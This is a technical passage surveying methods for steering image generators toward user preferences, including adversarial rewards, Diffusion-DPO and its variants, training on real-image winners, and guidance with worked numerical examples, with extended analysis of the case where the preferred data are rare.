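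In a third version, they replaced preference models with a reward built on DINO, a network that extracts general visual features. They froze DINO and trained a small classifier on top of it to separate reference images from generated ones, updating the classifier ten times for each generator update. Evaluators preferred the resulting images to the original model's 72.4% of the time for aesthetics. The generated images were as similar to the references with 200 reference images as with 1,000. The GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69, far less than when GenEval itself is the reward.

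Mao and colleagues found the KL penalty much less useful than Liu and colleagues did. With the penalty, Mao and colleagues' run reached a PickScore of only 21.84. Liu and colleagues stress that the penalty needs tuning and longer training, so too strong a penalty or too short a run could explain the disagreement.

The result of the adversarial version depends on the reference images. If the digit user's references were ordinary training data, retraining the reward would lower the score of zeros once the generator produced them more often than they appear in that data, as an ordinary discriminator would. To steer the generator toward zeros, the references would have to be zeros, and a user who can supply those has already done some of the labelling that comparisons were meant to avoid.

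*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator that can also score partly denoised images, so each step gets its own advantage instead of sharing the finished image's. It combines this with distillation, which trains a fast generator to imitate a slow one. The resulting four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 84.65 on DPG-Bench, which tests how well a model follows detailed prompts, and beat the original 40-step model.

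### Reshaping faces with one person's preferences

In *Sculpting NeRF Geometry*, Moore, Gong and Hodgkinson (2026) used a modest number of human comparisons to apply the two-stage method to EG3D, a pretrained GAN that generates three-dimensional faces. For each face, EG3D produces a density field, which gives the amount of material at every point in space, and renders pictures from it. The pictures look realistic, but the underlying shapes often have grooves and bumps, especially around the nose and the sides of the face. They wanted to improve the shapes without changing the pictures much.

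Moore and colleagues first asked several people to rank sets of three shapes, but the rankings did not converge on a stable preference. Working alone, one researcher then ranked batches of two to six shapes. The team kept only the best and worst of each batch, which gave 4,346 pairs.

Even the best shape in a batch could have defects, and a reward model trained on such winners might learn to favour those defects. To counter this, Moore and colleagues added a very clean shape from near the centre of the GAN's input space to every batch and ranked it above the other two. Shapes from that region are smooth but very similar to one another.

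The added shapes made the reward models look more accurate than they were. Moore and colleagues tried several ways of representing a face, and tested each model with and without the clean shapes:

| Input to the reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy without clean shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Density field | 97% | 91% |
| Depth maps from three angles | 91% | 74% |
| Depth map from one angle | 83% | 50% |
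| Points on the surface (PointNet) | 83% | 50% |

The last two models could recognise a clean shape but did no better than chance at choosing between ordinary ones. They responded mainly to the edges of the face. When Moore and colleagues fine-tuned the generator with these two rewards, the defects got worse, and the nose stretched further toward the camera with each update. Limiting the reward to between −10 and 10 helped suppress such distortions.

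The main run used the density-field model and continued to train EG3D's discriminator. The generator's loss had three parts: the usual GAN loss, the negative of the limited reward with a weight of 10, and the difference between the new and original density fields with a weight of 0.01. Fine-tuning used about 20,000 images and took at most ten hours on one consumer graphics card.

This design adds a separate reward to an ordinary discriminator's signal. The same combination failed on digits because the discriminator cancelled out the preference. Here the discriminator receives only the rendered pictures, while the reward applies to the shapes behind them, so the generator can improve a shape without making its picture look less real, and the two signals seldom conflict.

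Seventeen people then compared 40 faces before and after fine-tuning. They preferred the new shape in 506 of 680 answers (74.4%) and the old one in 141, so one researcher's taste was close enough to other people's to be useful. The FID of the rendered pictures worsened from 4.09 to 6.66. A control run without the reward reached 5.34, so about half of the increase came from continued training alone.

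The variation in surface depth between faces also fell by about a third. The clean shapes may have contributed, because they led the reward model to score average faces higher. It gave the average face a score of 17.9 and faces from the generator's full range a mean of 2.8. Still, in at least 93% of cases, the fine-tuned shape was closer to its own original than to the average.

Two reward models from other projects, which score rendered views, gave conflicting results. One rated the new version higher for 77% of faces and the other for only 39%, though the second may have been unsuited to faces. The density-field reward also did not transfer to a different generator. When Moore and colleagues used it to guide SphereHead, which generates whole heads, the surfaces blistered even though the scores rose.

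## Training directly on pairs

Training a reward model adds a stage, and fine-tuning against it can exploit its mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that stage and trains the generator directly on the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method for language models, where it matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with almost no hyperparameter tuning.

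### Solving for the reward

The derivation starts from the tilted distribution, $p^*(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Apart from a constant, a sample's reward is $\beta$ times the log of how much more likely the ideal generator makes it than the reference model does. Nobody can calculate $Z$, which is an average over everything the reference model could produce. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z$ is the same in both, so it cancels:

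$$P(x_1\succ x_2) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)} - \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_2)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\right).$$

In text-to-image generation every prompt has its own $Z$, so the constant cancels only if both images share a prompt.

The last step is to put the generator being trained, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ and minimise the negative log-probability of the user's choices. With $x_w$ for the winner of a pair and $x_l$ for the loser, the loss is

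$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}\right).$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty needs no separate term because the reference model in the ratios already accounts for it.

Training starts with $p_\theta = p_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted chance of either choice is 50%. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of a particular zero and halves that of a seven. The difference between the log-ratios becomes $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The predicted chance that the user picks the zero rises to 80%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

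The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If training instead halves the zero's probability and cuts the seven's to an eighth, the gap is still $\ln 4$, so the loss is the same. The lost probability must go to other images, and this pair gives no information about which ones.

### Denoising errors in place of likelihoods

A GAN cannot use this loss, because it has no usable formula for an image's probability. A diffusion model does assign each image a probability, but calculating it means averaging over every denoising path that could end at that image. In 2023 Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models by using denoising errors instead. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, adds noise to both images in a pair and has the trained network and the frozen reference model estimate that noise. For a noised image $x_t$ with true noise $\epsilon$, let

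$$\Delta(x) = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\epsilon\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)-\epsilon\|^2.$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the trained network denoises the image better than the reference model does. The loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(-k\,[\Delta(x_w)-\Delta(x_l)]\big),$$

where $k$ combines $\beta$ with the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level. Each training step needs only one randomly chosen noise level and no generated images.

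This convenience requires several approximations. Denoising errors give a lower bound on an image's log-probability, and the difference between two lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference. Diffusion-DPO also adds noise directly to the finished image, although the derivation calls for the path the model would have taken to generate it. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a variant, D3PO, that uses the model's own path.

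Another approximation is that the practical loss applies $-\log\sigma$ to the margin at each noise level and then averages, whereas the derivation averages the margins first. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain that by Jensen's inequality the result is an upper bound on the intended loss. Suppose the margin in favour of the zero is 3 at one noise level and −1 at another. The average margin is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 0.68. Training on the bound therefore pushes the network to favour the winner at every noise level, even though the user judged only the finished image.

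### A step that makes both images worse

If the user prefers a zero to a seven, one update on that pair moves the network's weights in the direction $-g_w+g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the zero's and the seven's denoising errors with respect to the weights. This should lower the zero's error and raise the seven's.

The two gradients usually overlap, because the same weights denoise both digits and a very noisy zero looks much like a very noisy seven. For example, if a network has only two weights, with $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the update direction is $(1,1)$. A step of 0.1 raises the zero's error by 0.1 and the seven's by $0.1\times2+0.1\times1=0.3$. With $k=1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, even though the network has become worse at drawing both digits.

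*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that during Diffusion-DPO training of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, the gap between winners and losers widened as intended, but the errors on both tended to rise. In a longer run, the scores from two reward models improved at first and then levelled off or fell, and the images became oversaturated.

Their remedy multiplies the loser's gradient by a factor $\lambda$. To a first approximation, a small step does not raise the winner's error if

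$$\lambda \le \frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive. In the two-weight example the limit is one half. Using it leaves the zero's error unchanged and raises the seven's by 0.05.

Calculating the limit from the weights would lengthen training by about 72%, so Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the network's output, which add almost no time. They then multiply the limit by $1-\mu$ as a safety allowance, but a large allowance can weaken the preference. With $\mu=0.5$ in the example, both digits' errors fall, but the seven's falls more, so the preference loss rises.

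Fu and colleagues trained on the second version of *Pick-a-Pic* and scored the results with automatic measures:

| Base model | Training | PickScore (×100) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.88 | −0.05 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.68 | 0.66 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.17 |
| | Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 21.74 | 0.62 |
| SDXL | None | 22.90 | 0.90 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.28 | 0.85 |
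| | Diffusion-DPO | 22.88 | 1.02 |
| | Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 23.08 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard raised the average win rate over the untuned model from 67% to 77%, as judged by five automatic scorers. But it did no better overall than ordinary fine-tuning, which trains only on the winners. The best $\mu$ for this model was 0.9, which leaves the loser only a tenth of its permitted weight when the gradients overlap strongly, so the two methods are similar. On the larger SDXL, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the scores, while the safeguarded loss raised them. A likely reason is that the dataset's winners are better than the images Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates but not better than SDXL's, so SDXL has little to gain from copying them.

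### Pairs from the training data

The DPO derivation does not require the generator to have produced the images in a pair, so the digit user's pairs can consist entirely of training images. The reference model learned from these images, so it gives both members of every pair a reasonable probability. It may not do so for pairs from another source.

Jiang and colleagues ran a small test that closely resembles this task. Their data were points in eight clusters, four of them marked as preferred. They fine-tuned a small diffusion model with Diffusion-DPO on random pairs. The model deviated from the ideal distribution even in two dimensions, and it collapsed with longer training. Half of the data were preferred, which made the test easier in that respect than one where 9.9% of the data are preferred.

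They suggest stopping early and exaggerating the change at generation time. At each denoising step, their method takes the difference between the predictions of the fine-tuned and reference models, multiplies it by a weight $w$, and adds it to the reference prediction. A second version replaces DPO with two ordinary diffusion models, one trained on winners and one on losers:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{winners}}-\epsilon_{\text{losers}}).$$

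Jiang and colleagues report that both versions gave higher rewards, lower FID and more variety than Diffusion-DPO on text-to-image models.

The second version uses the losers well when the preferred data are a minority. Suppose the digit user always picks a zero when a random pair contains one and otherwise chooses at random. Zeros then make up 19% of the winners, as before, but only 1% of the losers. If sampling with the combined predictions at $w=1$ drew exactly from $p_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{winners}}/p_{\text{losers}}$, 72% of the samples would be zeros. Real samplers only approximate that distribution, so the actual share would differ.

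### Real images as winners

When both images in a pair come from a generator, the winner may still be flawed. Several projects therefore use real data as the winners and the model's outputs as the losers.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDPO*, applied this to CogVideoX-5B, a video generator that often distorts people's limbs. They collected real clips of everyday actions, captioned them automatically, and had the model generate three videos from each caption as losers. The reference model moved slowly toward the trained one during fine-tuning. People ranked the results against those of four other models, and Cheng and colleagues converted the ranks into scores:

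| Training | Overall quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the real clips | 58.2 | 59.1 |
| VideoAlign (DPO on generated videos) | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| LiFT (weighting by a reward model) | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| RealDPO | 73.3 | 71.0 |

Cheng and colleagues call these scores win rates, but the scores average about 65%, whereas head-to-head win rates among five models would average 50% unless ties counted as wins. The models' ranking is still informative. Fine-tuning on the real clips alone made the videos worse than the original model's, while contrasting such clips with the model's own failures made them better. Automatic measures were less decisive, and a vision-language model rated RealDPO's motion slightly below that of both LiFT and VideoAlign.

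*When Preference Labels Fall Short* instead creates the losing image in each pair by damaging the winning one. It takes a professional photograph, finds the most eye-catching region, and has a weak image model redraw that region. The two images differ mainly there, so the comparison isolates a specific flaw. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on 512 such pairs slightly outscored a version trained with Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs.

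These pairs worked poorly on their own. The photographs differ greatly from what the model draws, so the project adds a warm-up stage that first moves the model toward them. It tested the stages separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using Ma and colleagues' HPSv3 reward model and the DeQA measure of image quality:

| Warm-up | Training on pairs | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5.98 | 3.70 |
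| No | Yes | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Yes | No | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Yes | Yes | 7.33 | 3.96 |

Most of the gain in preference score comes from the warm-up, and most of the gain in image quality comes from training on the pairs. The digit user should need the warm-up less, because the reference model has already learned from the images in the pairs.

The result depended on more human judgement than the 512 pairs, because the project chose its photographs using PickScore, which other researchers had fitted to human comparisons. HPSv3 learned from the photograph collection that supplied the winners, which may inflate the scores it gives. All six automatic scores were higher when the project used popular AI-generated images as winners instead of photographs, so choosing good examples seems to matter more than whether they are photographs.

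### Learning from liked images alone

The warm-up stage uses the loss from *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, whose method, Diffusion-DRO, sets liked images against the network's own samples, as described earlier. One network can serve as both reward model and generator because the method, like DPO, writes the reward as a log-ratio to the reference. Substituting that reward into the formula for the tilted distribution returns the trained model itself. Before the method applies its margin, the loss is

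$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\bar x_t)\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_{\text{copy}}(x_t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2,$$

where $\bar x_t$ is a noised version of an image the user likes and $x_t$ comes from a recent copy of the network. The first term is ordinary diffusion training, and the second is the push away from the copy. Without a sigmoid around the errors, averaging over noise levels needs no help from Jensen's inequality.

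The liked images in the experiments were the 500 images in *Pick-a-Pic* that an existing reward model scored highest, not photographs. People preferred Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned with Diffusion-DRO to the original model 75% of the time. They preferred it only 57% of the time to a version first fine-tuned on the same 500 images and then trained with Diffusion-DPO. Much of the improvement therefore came from the selected images, and the rest from using the model's own output as the losing image in each pair.

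### The generator as its own discriminator

Training a model to separate liked images from its own samples resembles what a GAN's discriminator does. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, make the connection exact. For a discriminator that has to tell real data from samples of a frozen reference model, the earlier formula for the best output becomes

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x)+p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right).$$

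Instead of training a separate network to approximate this function, Zheng and colleagues define the discriminator through a second generative model:

$$D_\theta(x) = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right).$$

They train it with the usual discriminator loss, using real data and samples from the reference model. If the model is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when $p_\theta = p_r$. The trained discriminator is therefore also the improved generator, and there is no need to train a second network from it.

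DPO uses the same log-ratio but compares it only between the members of a pair, so it can reach the same loss while lowering both probabilities. The discriminator loss is computed on each sample separately, so lowering the probability of a real image raises the loss on that image, whatever happens to the generated ones.

For diffusion models, the method again replaces log-probabilities with denoising errors, and it multiplies the log-ratio by a small number $\beta$ to keep the sigmoid from saturating. This changes the optimum, which, with a suitable weight on the generated samples, becomes proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-1/\beta}\,p_r^{\,1/\beta}$ and overcorrects the reference model's errors. For example, if 9.9% of the data are zeros but the reference model generates only 9.5%, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a target of about 14%. Zheng and colleagues therefore train briefly, make the best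 result the new reference, and repeat. Each round takes less than 1% of the original training. Over many rounds, FID fell from 1.85 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.96 to 1.26 on large images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Continuing ordinary diffusion training on CIFAR-10 did not help.

The goal of these experiments was to reproduce the data, not to match a user's preference. If the digit user supplied only zeros as the real data, the optimum under the same theorem would be the distribution of zeros alone. But a user who supplies only comparisons has no set of zeros to train on, and the winners of random pairs can't replace it because they are mostly other digits.

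### Compared with a critic that ranks

DiCGAN's critic and a model trained by DPO both learn from a user's pairs, but the critic's score comes from a network separate from the generator. In DPO, the score is the log-ratio of the generator to its reference, so changing the score changes the generator directly. Because probabilities must sum to one, a true log-ratio cannot rise for every image at once.

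| Method | Score of a sample | Samples whose score training lowers | What keeps samples realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCGAN | Output of the critic | Generated images and losers of pairs | The critic's comparison with its current training set |
| Diffusion-DPO | Log-ratio to the reference | Losers of stored pairs | The reference model |
| Diffusion-DRO | Log-ratio to the reference | Samples from a recent copy | The liked images and the reference model |
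| Direct Discriminative Optimization | Log-ratio to the reference | Samples from the reference | Real data |

DiCGAN's critic keeps training on the generator's output, so it can penalise smudges as they appear. Diffusion-DPO doesn't check the generator's output during training, so a smudge that appears in no pair can become more common without raising the loss. But it doesn't have to wait for someone to judge new images, and it avoids the instability of training two networks against each other. Methods that use the model's own samples as losers regain some of the critic's protection against smudges, but they have to generate images during training or between rounds.

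### Graded lists

With a user who never errs, the DPO loss keeps pushing winners and losers apart, but a quadratic penalty can set a limit. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, train on whole lists of images with graded rewards. For a list of $N$ images with rewards $r_i$, they give each image the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac1N,$$

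where a smaller $\tau$ puts more emphasis on the best image. Writing $s_i$ for the denoising estimate of the log-ratio, the loss is

$$-\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2.$$

Its minimum is at $s_i = N w_i/(2\lambda)$, which is always finite. For example, if a zero has reward 2.0, three other digits each have reward 0.5, and $\tau = \lambda = 1$, the target is 0.70 for the zero and −0.23 for each of the others.

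Wang and colleagues grouped the images in *Pick-a-Pic* by prompt and scored each image with PickScore. They then removed parts of the reward information to see which parts mattered. The untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward score of 0.17 on the same test prompts.

| Information used | ImageReward |
|---|---|
| Order of the list only | 0.58 |
| Best image only | 0.78 |
| Full scores | 0.81 |

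Knowing which image was best gave about 95% of the improvement, so the sizes of the reward gaps added little. Getting those sizes also requires a trained reward model, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

### Preferences that go in circles

These methods all assign each sample a single score, so none can represent a user who prefers shoe A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the data contains equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three shoes the same reward, so tilting leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged. But if the reference model draws A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the user would prefer the output of a generator that always draws C 85% of the time, counting ties as half.

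*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) treats training as a game between two generators, each trying to produce the samples that users prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither generator can change its distribution to raise its win rate after subtracting the penalty for leaving the reference. With a very weak penalty, the equilibrium for the three shoes is to produce each one third of the time, and no other generator can beat this mix more than half the time.

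The current model generates eight images per prompt, and training uses the best and worst as a pair. The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, except that the reference term is a weighted mixture of the original model and the previous version of the model being trained. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, weighting the two equally gave an ImageReward score of 0.89, compared with 0.69 with only the original model as the reference. The win rate over the untuned model, averaged across five automatic scorers, rose from 74.8% to 78.5%.

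The experiment supports mixing the two references but does not test circular preferences, because Hu and colleagues put each group of eight images in a single order, by average rank across the same five scorers, and chose the best and worst.

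## When the preferred data are rare

In the DiCGAN experiments, old faces made up 22.1% of the photographs and zeros made up 9.9% of the digits. A user may prefer data that are much rarer. In one test of GARNet, Yao and colleagues made six the preferred digit and kept only about 25 sixes in a set of roughly 45,000 digits, or 0.055%.

The table shows how much harder steering is when the preferred data are rare. It assumes that the user likes all preferred samples equally, has no preference among the rest, and starts with a generator that reproduces the data exactly.

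| | Old faces | Zeros | Sixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 22.1% | 9.9% | 0.055% |
| Random pairs with exactly one preferred sample | 34% | 18% | 0.11% |
| KL cost of producing only preferred samples (nats) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| Groups of 16 outputs with at least one preferred sample | 98% | 81% | 0.9% |
| Rounds of choosing from pairs to pass 90% preferred | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Draws per preferred sample | 4.5 | 10 | 1,800 |

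### Fewer useful answers

A user who wants sixes and doesn't care about the other digits can give a useful answer only when a pair contains exactly one six. If $p$ is the share of the data that the user prefers, a random pair is useful with probability $2p(1-p)$. Collecting 100 useful answers would take about 560 random pairs for a user who wants zeros and 90,000 for one who wants sixes. At three to five seconds per pair, that is less than an hour for zeros and 75 to 125 hours for sixes.

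Fewer comparisons are wasted when the user's preferences are graded. If the user prefers the smaller of any two digits, for example, about 90% of random pairs have a winner, though some pairs must still include the rare favourite.

Learning from the losers is harder still. In theory, Jiang and colleagues' method of combining a model of winners with a model of losers would raise zeros to 72% of the output and sixes to 67%. The figure for sixes depends on an accurate estimate of how rarely a six loses. A six loses only to another six, and two sixes meet about once in 3.2 million random pairs, so a realistic number of losers would include no sixes from which to estimate that probability.

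### Stronger tilts and costlier mistakes

Suppose the user picks the preferred digit 82% of the time, so the fitted reward gap is 1.5. A tilt with $\beta=0.34$ then produces 90% zeros if the user prefers zeros, but only 4.4% sixes if the user prefers sixes. Reaching 90% sixes requires a $\beta$ of about 0.15, which also amplifies reward errors. An image whose reward is 0.5 too high becomes about four times too likely relative to correctly scored images at $\beta=0.34$, and about 25 times too likely at the smaller $\beta$.

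False positives also matter more. A reward model might recognise every preferred sample but give 1% of the others the same high score. If the generator then produced only high-scoring samples, in their original proportions, 97% of the faces would be old and 92% of the digits would be zeros. If the user preferred sixes instead, only 5% of the digits would be sixes.

### Groups with nothing to reward

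In Flow-GRPO and similar methods, if the reward is 1 for a six and 0 for anything else, every group-relative advantage is zero in a group without a six. *JKO-GRPO* (2026), on robot control, and *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), on reasoning models, both point out that such a group provides no learning signal. With 16 outputs per group, a group would lack the preferred digit 19% of the time for zeros and 99.1% of the time for sixes, and the designer would still have to generate every image.

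When one of the 16 outputs is a six, it has an advantage of 3.87, while the other 15 have −0.26 each. The update therefore depends heavily on one image, including its accidental features, such as a thick stroke. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes the same problem in training software agents, where the gradient at low success rates depends on one or two lucky attempts and is very noisy.

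DiffusionNFT's updates also become weaker. With a yes-or-no reward and $b=0.1$, the ideal update at pure noise moves the velocity only 1.1% of the way to that of a sixes-only model. When zeros are preferred, it moves the velocity nearly twice the distance to that of a zeros-only model. The update toward sixes is stronger once a partly denoised image resembles a six, but few images come to resemble one.

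A graded reward can help because it also ranks the failures. For example, a reward network might score a five with a closed loop above a one because the five looks more like a six. A group without any sixes still has positive and negative advantages, and training shifts the generator toward loops, which may make sixes more likely in later groups. This works only if moving toward higher-scoring digits eventually leads the generator to sixes. A network that has seen very few sixes may rank the other digits almost arbitrarily, and group-relative advantages would exaggerate the differences in their scores.

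### Rewarding rarity itself

*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (Kim, Wi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiPO, which uses a graded reward to make unusual images more common. "Minority" here means images from low-density regions of the model's distribution, not images that a user prefers. MiPO adds heavy noise to a generated image, has the original model reconstruct it in one step, and uses the reconstruction error as the reward. These errors almost always differ between images, so nearly every group of images gives a training signal. MiPO also uses a KL penalty.

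The aim of the MiPO training was to improve image recognition. A diffusion model can classify an image by finding the label that best helps it predict the noise added to that image. After training, Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73% to about 81% for low-density images and from 79% to about 83% for high-density ones. On LabelMe, a set of more cluttered scenes, accuracy fell from 63% to 55%.

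The generated images became slightly more unusual, with the average minority score rising from 0.213 to 0.229. One automatic preference score, HPSv3, fell from 5.76 to 4.41, while another, ImageReward, rose from 0.18 to 0.23. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between unusual content and visual quality.

For a user who wants sixes, MiPO's reward is a poor substitute for comparisons, because a smudge or an oddly written seven could score as high as a six. Using it might produce more varied candidates, but the user would still have to pick out the sixes.

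### Losing the subset

In curated retraining, a rare subset can disappear before the user can choose it. If sixes make up 0.055% of a generator's output, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains no sixes 57% of the time, and a model retrained only on such a sample has none to learn from. The retraining theorem doesn't help here, because the retraining it describes multiplies existing probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero.

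Larger batches reduce this risk but don't remove the difficulty. Choosing 2,500 winners from pairs requires 5,000 draws, which contain 2.8 sixes on average and have a 6% chance of containing none. Even if the user always picks a six when there is one, the share of sixes can at most double each round. Passing 90% takes 13 rounds, or 32,500 choices, and the first few models are trained on only a handful of sixes.

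DiCGAN's data replacement carries a similar risk. With the settings from its digit run, the first replacement would discard all 25 real sixes. A generator that had learned the proportions perfectly would produce about 28 new ones, but one that had failed to learn sixes would produce none, so later comparisons could not include any.

The designer can protect the subset by keeping its real examples in every training set. Mixing in the original data at random helps much less. When winners of pairs make up one third of the training data, the limit described earlier is twice the starting share, so sixes never exceed 0.11%. Giving extra weight to the rare images, as Wei and colleagues did for classes at risk of disappearing, avoids that limit. But a model that trains repeatedly on the same 25 images may start to copy them.

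### GARNet's 25 sixes

For the GARNet test, Yao and colleagues kept a random 0.5% of the sixes in the training set and all of the other digits. Each comparison paired a six with another digit, and the six always won. The published samples show that the trained generator could generate sixes.

Yao and colleagues then added generated sixes to a digit classifier's training data. Its accuracy on sixes rose by 8.9 percentage points, mainly because it misclassified fewer of them as fives, fours and eights. Accuracy on the other digits barely changed. They compared this classifier with one trained without extra sixes, so the result does not show whether GARNet is better than simpler remedies, such as repeating the 25 real sixes or shifting and rotating them slightly.

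A rival method, Elastic-InfoGAN, failed to generate sixes from the same data. Yao and colleagues say it failed because it relies on class labels and had too few sixes. But Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Elastic-InfoGAN*, present it as a method for unlabelled images. It sorts images into categories and estimates how common each category is. In their test on video frames of faces, the largest class had about 13 times as many images as the smallest, whereas in the GARNet test each of the other digits was about 200 times as common as six.

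The test therefore compared GARNet, which was given the identity of all 25 sixes, with a method designed to work without labels. It shows that GARNet can use a few known examples, but not that comparisons work better than labels.

The comparisons also contained a lot of hidden supervision, because they all follow from knowing which images are sixes. Pairing each of the 25 sixes with every image of another digit gives about 1.13 million comparisons. Labelling all 45,000 images to find the sixes would take about 12.5 hours at one image per second. If the user spent that time judging random pairs instead, only 10 to 17 of the answers would compare a six with another digit. So labelling first is much faster when a rare category is easy to recognise. The result is most relevant to a user who already has a few dozen good examples, such as a biologist with 25 known peptides.

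The model may also have copied sixes from its training data. If the test used GARNet's usual digit settings, training drew five million lists, and each six appeared about 200,000 times. Yao and colleagues compared generated faces and shoes with their nearest training images and found no exact copies, but they report no such check for the sixes. They also show pictures of the generated sixes without measuring how varied they are or what share of the output they make up.

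In the earlier DiCGAN paper, Yao and colleagues wrote that their method cannot handle extremely limited preferred data, such as a few examples or only one. GARNet may have done better because the two methods use real data differently. GARNet's ranker gets all its real images from the comparisons, so pairing every six with another digit makes half of those images sixes, about 900 times their share of the training set. DiCGAN's ranking loss could use the same pairs, but its Wasserstein term draws from the whole training set, so with batches of 50, a real six would appear in only about one batch in 36.

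The GARNet result doesn't show that the few-shot problem is solved. Twenty-five sixes are far more than one or two, and a six shares its strokes and curves with thousands of other digits in the data. A rare kind of image that has less in common with the rest of the data would probably be harder to learn.

### Drawing and rejecting

A designer can also leave the reference model unchanged and use a judge to discard the outputs the user doesn't want. If the judge makes no mistakes, the remaining samples follow the restricted distribution exactly and keep all the variety of the reference model's preferred outputs.

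Rejection takes about 1,800 draws to produce each six, or 90,000 network evaluations for a diffusion model with 50 denoising steps. A person judging one image per second would need about half an hour to find each six. Rejection is therefore practical for old faces or zeros, and for a much rarer subset if the user needs only a few samples.

A classifier can judge the images faster, but it has to be extremely accurate. Even one that accepts every six can wrongly accept no more than one in 16,000 other digits if at least 90% of the images it accepts are to be sixes.

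### Guiding a frozen model

Guidance uses a classifier during generation, so the designer doesn't have to wait for a good sample to appear by chance. Let $r(x)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that the user wants image $x$. At each denoising step, the sampler adds $\omega\nabla\log r$ to the model's own gradient, which steers the image toward

$$p_\omega(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,r(x)^\omega.$$

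A larger weight $\omega$ can compensate for rarity. Suppose $r$ is 0.99 for every six and 0.01 for every other digit. If the sampler reached this target exactly, sixes would make up 5% of the output with $\omega=1$, 84% with $\omega=2$ and 99.8% with $\omega=3$. But a larger weight would not suppress zeros that the classifier confidently mistakes for sixes.

Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, trained small classifiers on yes-or-no labels and used them to guide pretrained diffusion models. The wanted share rose to about 99% in all five tasks:

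| Images to avoid | Wanted share before | Wanted share after | Unwanted examples used | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevens with a crossbar | 88.1% | 99.6% | 10 | Under 2 minutes |
| Churches with watermarks | 88.6% | 99.2% | 30 | About 3 minutes |
| Fish photographs with human faces | 31.4% | 99.0% | 30 | At most 3 minutes |
| Malformed bedrooms | 87.4% | 98.6% | 100 | About 15 minutes |
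| People with unwanted text | 76.3% | 98.8% | 100 | At most 5 minutes |

These results show that guidance can work with very little feedback, but none of the wanted subsets was rare. In four tasks the unwanted images were the minority. The researchers supplied the labels themselves, using fairly clear criteria, and judged the variety of the results only by eye. Measuring the final shares of wanted and unwanted images took thousands more labels.

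The fish task is the closest to steering toward a minority of the data. Yoon and colleagues labelled ten wanted and ten unwanted images, trained a classifier, generated new images with its guidance, and repeated the process. The share of unwanted images fell from 68.6% to 17.8%, then 7.5%, then 2.2% over three rounds, and extra guidance steps reduced it to 1.0%. Training once on the same total number of labels left 6.8% unwanted. Labelling in rounds works better because the new images reveal the current classifier's mistakes.

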